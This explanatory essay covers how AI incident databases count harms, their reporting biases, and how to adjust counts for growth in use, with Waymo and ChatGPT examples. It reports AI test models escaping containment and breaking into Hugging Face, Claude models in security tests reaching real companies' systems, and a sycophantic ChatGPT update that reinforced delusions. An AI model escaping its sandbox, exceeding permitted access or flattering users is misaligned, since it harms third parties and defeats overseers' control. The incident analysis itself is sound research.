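AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) includes controversies and ordinary algorithms, so it can list disputes that the other records would leave out. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open record.

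The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's entries by cause, type of risk and severity (MIT AI Incident Tracker, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). It adds no incidents of its own, so a trend in the tracker doesn't independently confirm the same trend in the AIID.

### What changes the counts besides harm

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it, and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. The pass rates multiply. If half the cases passed each stage, 1.6% of harms would become entries. If 60% passed each stage, 4.7% would, and the count would triple with no change in harm.

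Press attention affects several of these stages. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. An insurance paper, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), describes two opposing effects. Attention tends to grow with AI use, so incidents appear to rise with use even if harm does not. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering each new failure. The paper says the second effect is probably much stronger, though this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

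Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) found that news coverage per fatal aviation accident increased between 1996 and 2017, even though accidents became rarer. A safety record built from news stories could have missed much of the decline in accidents.

The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. The share adjusts for the volume of AI coverage, but it is weak evidence about safety because it would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' products and profits while harm stayed the same.

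Editors' choices can create a cluster of incidents too. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch includes more than 40 incidents from before 2026, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, so the counts for past years keep growing.

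The Kosovo search partly corrected a bias toward stories in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, and found that all three rely mainly on English-language sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and organizations. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But OpenAI's chatbot is among the most widely used and closely watched, so this ranking can't show whose systems are more dangerous.

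Duplicate entries are a particular problem in the OECD monitor. It adds articles to an existing entry for only four days after an event first appears, so later articles are likely to become separate entries. Lawsuits and follow-up stories often come months later. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one distinct case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

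Changes in rules and methods can also shift the counts. In November 2024, the OECD replaced its older sorting software with language models. It is reclassifying earlier events the same way, but the older and newer parts of the record will not be fully comparable until it finishes. The AIID's October 2026 guide clarifies that editors may list both a campaign and a notable event within it, which could add entries without any new harm.

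Many harms never reach the news, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered. Companies may keep other cases in internal logs. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site, launched by the nonprofit MITRE in April 2025, where companies can report incidents confidentially. These reports may help other companies avoid the same failures, but they don't add to the public count.

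Some victims don't know AI was involved. For example, a bank's credit-scoring model might unfairly turn down applicants from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal, and the bank may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern. Scam victims may realize a video was fake but have no way to tell which tool made it. According to Booth, more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer.

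Harms that build up slowly are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the example of a child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, with no single event to report. Every case in that study came from a journalist, regulator, platform or someone involved in a lawsuit, and none included a child's own account.

### One break-in or hundreds?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the break-in. The number of incidents depends on what one counts:

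| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the AIID | 1 |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | at least 2 |
| Platforms breached | 5 |
| Reports attached to the AIID entry | 12 |
| Agents that joined | about 700 |
| Automated actions | tens of thousands |

The AIID lists the break-in once, as *Incident 1604*. The OECD has two entries for it, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), posted on July 21, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), posted a week later. The second entry adds four more platforms. The number of automated actions comes from Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

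Atherton and McGregor's guide supports counting the break-in once. Under it, editors can use a single entry for an operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective, and should not create an entry for every post or transaction. They could add a separate entry if one of the other platforms had suffered a distinct harm.

One incident is the sensible count for someone studying how often such break-ins happen, because the 700 agents took part in the same operation rather than failing independently. A hurricane that destroys 700 of a town's 1,200 houses is likewise counted as one hurricane. The 58% of agents that took part is also weak evidence of how likely any other AI agent is to join a break-in. If the 1,200 agents had been independent, the margin of error on that figure would be only about three percentage points, but they shared the same circumstances and could influence one another,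 so the evidence is closer to a single observation.

Counting incidents leaves out how large each one was. This matters less for hurricanes, because most storms have a recorded loss, and the total damage is the same whether researchers count storms or landfalls. The AIID has no comparable measure of size. Scammers' use of a fake image of a missing dog to demand money from a Florida family counts as one incident, and so does Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users.

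What counts as one incident also affects comparisons between companies. The AI Incident Database gives separate numbers to two cases from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, both dated July 30, 2026. In one, a Claude model reached a real company's database during four test runs. In the other, according to the AI Incident Database, a different Claude model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into a real company's application. Separate entries are reasonable because the models and events differed. But a simple tally would give Anthropic two incidents and OpenAI one, although far more agents took part in the OpenAI break-in.

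Researchers can try to estimate the number of harms behind each entry, but a few entries can then dominate the total. In the AIID, Mengesha and colleagues found two entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 12 in 2025, which they estimated to represent two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase in estimated harms came from two entries that summarized a wider problem. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harm. OpenAI's decision to publish a figure therefore affected the total far more than any individual case did.

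The most useful record would keep several counts for each event, including the number of victims and the number of AI systems involved. Researchers could then choose the count that fits their question.

### What the law requires companies to report

A few laws now require companies to report serious incidents to a government, whether or not the press covers them. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or lending, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and infrastructure failures.

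Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities have no duty to combine the two sets of reports or make them public, so the EU may never publish an overall total.

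California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law targets catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Individual reports stay confidential, and the first anonymized annual summary is not due until 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similarly narrow.

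As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically on AI incidents. Most of the scams, false legal citations and deepfakes in the public databases would probably fall outside the California and New York laws, so those laws will add information about rare, severe events but little about the harms that make up most of the public records.

When a reporting duty takes effect, the count can jump even if harm stays the same. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms of some kind every year and the press covers 5% of them, so the record lists 50. A new law then requires companies to report, and they report 400. The press still covers 5% of the other 600, which adds 30. The record now has 430 incidents, over eight times as many as the year before. If the number of harms had fallen by half and companies had reported the same share, the count would still have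 more than quadrupled.

The EU rules could also produce duplicates, because the provider and the deployer may both report the same failure. A legal duty to report also does not guarantee a complete record. Aviation has international rules for investigating accidents, yet *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. It also cites a study in which pilots in Greece told interviewers that fear of blame and career damage discouraged them from reporting incidents. AI companies that face lawsuits have similar reasons to interpret a reporting duty narrowly.

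### Which conclusions the records support

Incident records are good evidence that a kind of harm exists. A single well-documented case of a chatbot inventing citations in a court filing shows that this can happen, and the reports attached to the record often explain how. Regulators and developers can use such cases to decide what to test for, even if they don't know how common the problem is.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. To make that bound reliable, researchers should still remove duplicates and check the sources, since many entries describe unproven allegations. The true number may also be far higher than the minimum. The same researchers used company and survey data to estimate that chatbots gave harmful or inadequate responses in about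 4 million US conversations involving self-harm in 2025.

A country with no entries may have no AI incidents, or it may have few journalists who cover AI and no contributor who reads its language, so an empty record is not evidence of safety. The number of incidents alone cannot show how risky a system is, because the number also depends on how much people use the system. Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts to compare safety without a sound measure of use and an account of what the record misses.

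Trends in the total are also hard to interpret. Globaia, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the AIID recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. The count can't show how much of this roughly fourfold rise came from more harm and how much from more reporting. Harm may well have increased, since many more people now use AI and new tools have made some kinds of fraud much easier.

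Changes in the mix of incidents are somewhat more informative. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022, about twice as fast as the total. An equal rise in press attention across all categories could not explain this difference, so it is some evidence that malicious use has become a larger part of the problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because a deepfake of a politician makes a better news story than a faulty credit score, and coverage of deepfakes may have grown faster than coverage of other harms. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of the coverage while others declined or came and went.

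A trend is easier to trust when companies must report every event of a narrowly defined kind. For example, US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, even if no journalist writes about them. Those filings can show whether reported crashes are becoming more common, as long as the reporting rules stay the same.

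## Adjusting past AI incidents for today's scale of use

Researchers can update an old count of AI incidents in much the same way as an old hurricane loss. They start from the recorded incidents, allow for those that never reached the record, and replace the old amount of use with today's:

adjusted incidents = recorded incidents ÷ share reported × growth in use × change in harm per unit of use

Growth in AI use corresponds to growth in exposure. The last factor resembles the vulnerability ratio that the standard hurricane formulas leave out. It equals one if each use is as likely to cause harm as before, and less than one if AI has become safer. Leaving it out is harder to justify for AI, because a repeat of the 1926 Miami hurricane is easy to imagine, while the AI model behind a 2023 incident has probably been replaced several times.

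Suppose a database lists 50 incidents of some kind from 2023, when only 5% of such incidents were reported. That means about 1,000 took place. If use has since grown ninefold and each use is now a third as likely to cause harm, about 3,000 would take place this year. If 10% are now reported, the database will list about 300. This year's record should be compared with the 300, while the 3,000 estimates actual harm.

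The share of incidents that get reported is usually a guess. If the 2023 share could have been anywhere from 2% to 10%, the estimate ranges from 1,500 to 7,500, even if the other factors are known exactly.

### How quickly an average goes out of date

Exposure on most coasts grows slowly enough that a few years make little difference. Normalizing Hurricane Alicia's loss from 1983 to 2022 increases it 9.6-fold, or about 6% a year, including inflation. At that rate, this year's expected loss is only 12% above the average of the past three years.

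AI use can grow much faster. Suppose use triples every year and harm per use stays the same, so that a product causes one incident in its first year, three in its second and nine in its third. The average is 4.3 a year, but the fourth year brings 27 incidents, more than six times as many. If use grows by a factor of g each year, the general formula is:

this year's rate ÷ average of the past three years = 3 ÷ (1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³)

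ChatGPT shows how much g can change. It had 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, according to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). By early December 2026 it had just over 1.2 billion, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Its weekly users quadrupled in the first 14 months and grew by half in the next 14.

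| Example | Yearly growth factor | This year's rate ÷ past three years' average |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Alicia's loss, 1983–2022 | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT users, October 2025–December 2026 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Use that triples each year | 3 | 6.2 |
| ChatGPT users, August 2024–October 2025 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Index of frontier AI use, 2023–2025 | 4.4 | 10.3 |

The last row comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which combines several measures of how much people and businesses use the most advanced AI models. All the ratios assume three full years of growth at the same rate. A projection based on ChatGPT's growth up to October 2025 would have given over 3 billion weekly users by December 2026, so actual figures for each year are safer than an assumed growth rate.

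Using only the latest year's incidents would reduce the error from sixfold to threefold when use triples, but it would leave fewer incidents to count. Scaling each year's incidents by the growth in use since that year, then averaging the results, keeps all the data.

### Choosing a measure of use

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur." *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that choosing a measure of exposure is part of deciding what question to ask and shouldn't be left as a later correction. Different AI harms call for different measures of exposure.

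| Measure of use | Harms it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Emotional dependence, encouragement of self-harm | Counts light and heavy users equally |
| Conversations or messages | Wrong or dangerous advice | Treats trivial and serious questions alike |
| Tokens | Faulty code, mass-produced spam | Some models use far more tokens for the same task |
| Business spending on AI models | Losses to companies that use AI | Changes with prices as well as use |
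| Agent hours | Deleted data, break-ins | Agents differ in speed and in what they may do |
| Miles driven | Crashes | Some roads are more dangerous than others |

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Token counts are a suitable measure of use for harms that depend on how much text or code a model produces, but a "reasoning" model may generate thousands of extra tokens of intermediate reasoning before giving a short answer. Google's counts also include tokens from the AI it builds into ordinary searches, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

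The choice of measure can change the result a great deal. In the same paper, business spending on AI models grew 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, while publicly reported incidents involving generative AI roughly doubled, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold between late 2023 and October 2025, so incidents per user fell by only about 73%. Neither figure is a good measure of whether chatbots became safer for their users, because the number of users leaves out growth in how much each person uses them, and business spending leaves out most personal use.

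Users and messages can also grow at different rates. ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. Messages are probably the better measure of exposure to harmful advice, because someone who asks ten medical questions a day has more chances of getting a bad answer than someone who asks one a month.

A count of users may be almost useless for AI agents, because one person can run hundreds of them. The length of the tasks that agents can finish on their own is also doubling about every four months, so the same number of tasks can include much more unsupervised work. The number of hours that agents work would reflect both changes. But an hour of work by an agent that can move money carries more risk than an hour by one that can only read documents, so researchers would ideally count the two separately.

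Some victims of AI incidents never use AI. A criminal with one voice-cloning tool can call thousands of people, so the number of people using such tools is a poor measure of how many receive the calls. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data on age with surveys of how many people scammers have contacted. This would estimate how many people are exposed, much like counting the houses in a storm's path.

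### Driverless cars, the best-measured case

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crashes and the miles its cars drive without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles in five US metropolitan areas. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
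|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's crash count keeps rising because its cars drive more. Three months earlier, they had driven 220.6 million miles with 0.71 injury crashes per million. These rates imply that injury crashes rose from about 156 to about 182, or 17%, while mileage rose 23%. Someone who saw only the crash count would think the cars were becoming more dangerous, although the rate had fallen slightly.

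An average of past years can greatly understate how many incidents to expect when use has grown. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police, or 16 a year, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. In the first half of 2026, the cars drove about 100 million miles. At the earlier crash rate per mile, that pace would produce about 256 such crashes a year, 16 times the earlier average.

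Waymo builds the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would make a company look safer or more dangerous depending on which cities it had chosen.

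Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The adjustment comes from national estimates and may be wrong for particular cities, but it accounts for little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

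The IIHS study is more independent and reached a similar result. Its researchers removed duplicates and minor bumps from the federal crash reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

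Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while many human drivers have old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest cars. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain very little of the difference, although Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

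#### What the crash rates leave uncertain

The most serious crashes are still too rare for precise comparison. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, warns that there is still too little data to judge their effect on road deaths and thinks it will take a billion miles. A rough calculation supports this. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's mileage and 11 over a billion miles. With only three deaths expected, it would be hard to distinguish a fleet half as deadly as human drivers from one with the same death rate.

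Empty cars complicate the comparison further. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside, so there was no passenger to injure. Among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human-driven cars. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

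A fleet with many empty cars may really injure fewer people per mile, but a passenger wants to know the risk of an occupied trip. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, dividing all its injury crashes by the occupied miles would double the rate to 1.34 per million, still well below the human benchmark. That rate would overstate the risk to passengers, since some of those crashes involved empty cars.

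Even this calculation is impossible for Waymo's competitors using public data. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The same federal records contain 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but without their mileage, nobody can say which company's cars crashed more often per mile. Jang avoids the problem by comparing types of crash instead of rates, and finds that in serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually the one hit. Such comparisons help show how the cars drive, but they don't measure how often the cars crash.

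Finally, the adjustment formula estimates the harm from using AI but leaves out any harm that the AI prevents. If Waymo's cars replace human-driven ones, for example, total crashes and injuries on the road could fall even as those involving Waymo's cars rise.

### A small share of ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

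If the shares have stayed the same, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users now include about 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. When ChatGPT had 100 million users, the same 0.15% share for suicidal planning would have been 150,000 people. The shares may have changed as new kinds of people started using ChatGPT, so these figures are projections.

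The 1.2 million figure measures exposure, meaning the number of people a bad answer could harm. It is not a count of AI incidents, because most of these people might have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have received useful help. The number harmed also depends on how often ChatGPT answers badly and how often a bad answer makes someone's situation worse.

Small errors in detection could change the estimate considerably. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15%. The figure also covers only one week, and the total for a year would be higher because different people would have such conversations in different weeks.

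OpenAI published the figures together with an update meant to improve ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the update reduced answers falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. In tests, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91% for questions about suicide and from 27% to 92% for those involving psychosis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

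Since then, ChatGPT's users have grown by half. If the improvement lasted and people had these conversations as often as before, there would still be 48% to 70% fewer bad answers than before the update, so the earlier record would overstate the present problem. The number of users would have to grow between threefold and fivefold to cancel the improvement.

This conclusion relies on OpenAI grading its own product. An answer can meet the company's standards and still harm someone, and harm may build up over many answers that each look acceptable. Counting deaths or injuries among users would be a more direct test, but researchers would need to know what those people asked ChatGPT and what might have happened without it.

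### When many users fail together

Growth in use can make incidents larger as well as more frequent. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, they cost about $10 million a year in total, and annual losses above $20 million occur less than once in 500 years. If all the companies rely on one model and a single fault makes them all fail, the average is still $10 million a year, but the companies lose $1 billion at once, on average once a century.

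If the number of companies triples, independent failures become three times as common but stay the same size, while failures from a shared fault become no more common but cost $3 billion each. An incident count would not show this growth in losses from shared faults. In the fifty years or more before the first shared failure, someone relying on the count might also conclude that AI caused no losses.

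Real systems fall in between. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of business uses. In 2025, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because the model had become so flattering that it could reinforce users' delusions. The model's users received the update at roughly the same time, so one decision could have harmed people in many places. Researchers also found a security flaw that exposed customer data in every agent built with a Salesforce product.

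Such failures are limited because each supplier offers several models with different weaknesses and most developers keep a backup model from another supplier. A backup helps when a service stops working, because the developer notices and switches, but much less when a model keeps running and gives subtly bad answers.

Individual failures also seem to be getting more expensive. An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline had to honor it. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have sued AI companies over deaths. These cases suggest that people now rely on AI for decisions with more at stake, but they don't establish an average cost, since the largest claims attract the most attention.

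If the cost of each incident grows, the frequency of very large losses can grow even faster. Under the power law for hurricanes, for example, tripling every loss makes losses above a fixed amount nearly five times as common. Whether AI losses follow a similar curve is unknown.

### Published attempts at an incident rate

The insurance paper's index is the broadest attempt to compare AI incidents with AI use. The paper's lead author works for a company that insures AI. Half of the index measures incidents, combining entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on content they removed or accounts they banned. The other half measures use, combining ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, tokens, and business spending, which is counted twice.

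From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the use index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. With any one source left out, the fall is between 69% and 89%.

That check can't reveal an error that several sources share. The ratio depends on both how much harm each use causes and how much of that harm people record. If the share recorded fell by half, the same data would imply a 61% decline in harm per use instead of 80%. The companies' figures include harmful content that moderators stopped, so a company that hires more moderators will appear to have more incidents.

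The paper makes one comparison within a single company, which avoids matching one firm's incidents with another's use. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation reports and actions grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so reports and actions per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have raised the counts, so the actual improvement could be larger. The evidence that harm per use has fallen is still much stronger than the evidence that it has fallen by 80%.

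Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct incident counts for reporting delays, media attention and growth in use. They tested the approach on driverless cars because California requires companies to report their test collisions and mileage. If the AI Incident Database were a good guide to the number of collisions, its monthly counts should have risen and fallen with California's. From 2019 to early 2025, they barely did (a correlation of 0.12), and shifting one record by up to six months to allow for delays didn't raise the correlation much.

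Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of driverless-car incidents in the database was flat, while incidents per million miles declined. But with at most four incidents in any month, the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

For deepfakes, the researchers had no equivalent of mileage, so they counted how many programmers had bookmarked, or "starred," eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. After adjusting for this and for Google searches, they found a lasting increase in deepfake incidents from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But stars measure programmers' interest, and one tool can power an app with millions of users. The result is therefore better evidence of when deepfake incidents became common relative to the available tools than of the risk from each use.

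Insurers already use this kind of rate for cars. The paper on pricing driverless-car liability uses Waymo's miles to measure exposure and weights the evidence by credibility, an actuarial method that gives a company's own record more weight as that record grows. The paper addresses the problem of expansion into new conditions, where a rate from Phoenix may be a poor guide to a city with snow, however many miles the cars have driven in Arizona.

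For other kinds of AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends basing a business's insurance premium partly on how much it uses the AI, instead of only on its revenue or number of employees. Use can jump when a company moves from a trial to everyday operation, even if its revenue stays the same. Most insurers have little data on use. They limit their losses by excluding large outages at model suppliers and capping payouts at tens of millions of dollars.

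### Do past incidents understate present harm?

Past incident counts understate the present number of harms when use has grown faster than harm per use has fallen. If use triples, harm per use must fall by more than two-thirds for the total to decline. Over the period covered by the insurance index, incidents per use would have had to fall by 95% to keep the total from rising. They fell by about 80%, so the total nearly quadrupled.

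The claim therefore holds for those years as a whole, and for Waymo's crashes, where mileage has grown much faster than safety has improved. It probably fails for ChatGPT's bad answers about suicide and psychosis since October 2025, if OpenAI's estimates are right. It could fail more often in future, because user growth has slowed and a company can improve its model for all users at once, whereas a building code can't strengthen every house in Florida in a week.

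Scaling up past incident counts can't estimate harms that earlier systems were unable to cause, because zero incidents multiplied by any amount of growth is still zero. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. The chatbots of 2023 couldn't do this, so their incident record contains no such cases to scale up.

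A record with no incidents is only weak evidence of safety, even when the system could have caused the harm. Suppose agents work for a million hours without a serious break-in. The true rate could still be as high as three per million hours (the upper end of a 95% range). If agents then work 100 million hours a year, the clean record is consistent with up to 300 break-ins a year. That limit applies only if the new agents are no more capable or reckless than the old ones.

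Testing is more informative than the incident record for new AI abilities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers use safety test results in place of past losses, and that risk modelers build catastrophe scenarios for AI, as they do for hurricanes and cyberattacks. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before it harms anyone, but they cannot by themselves show how often people will use it or how much damage will follow. Insurers would have to estimate both without a loss record to check their estimates against.
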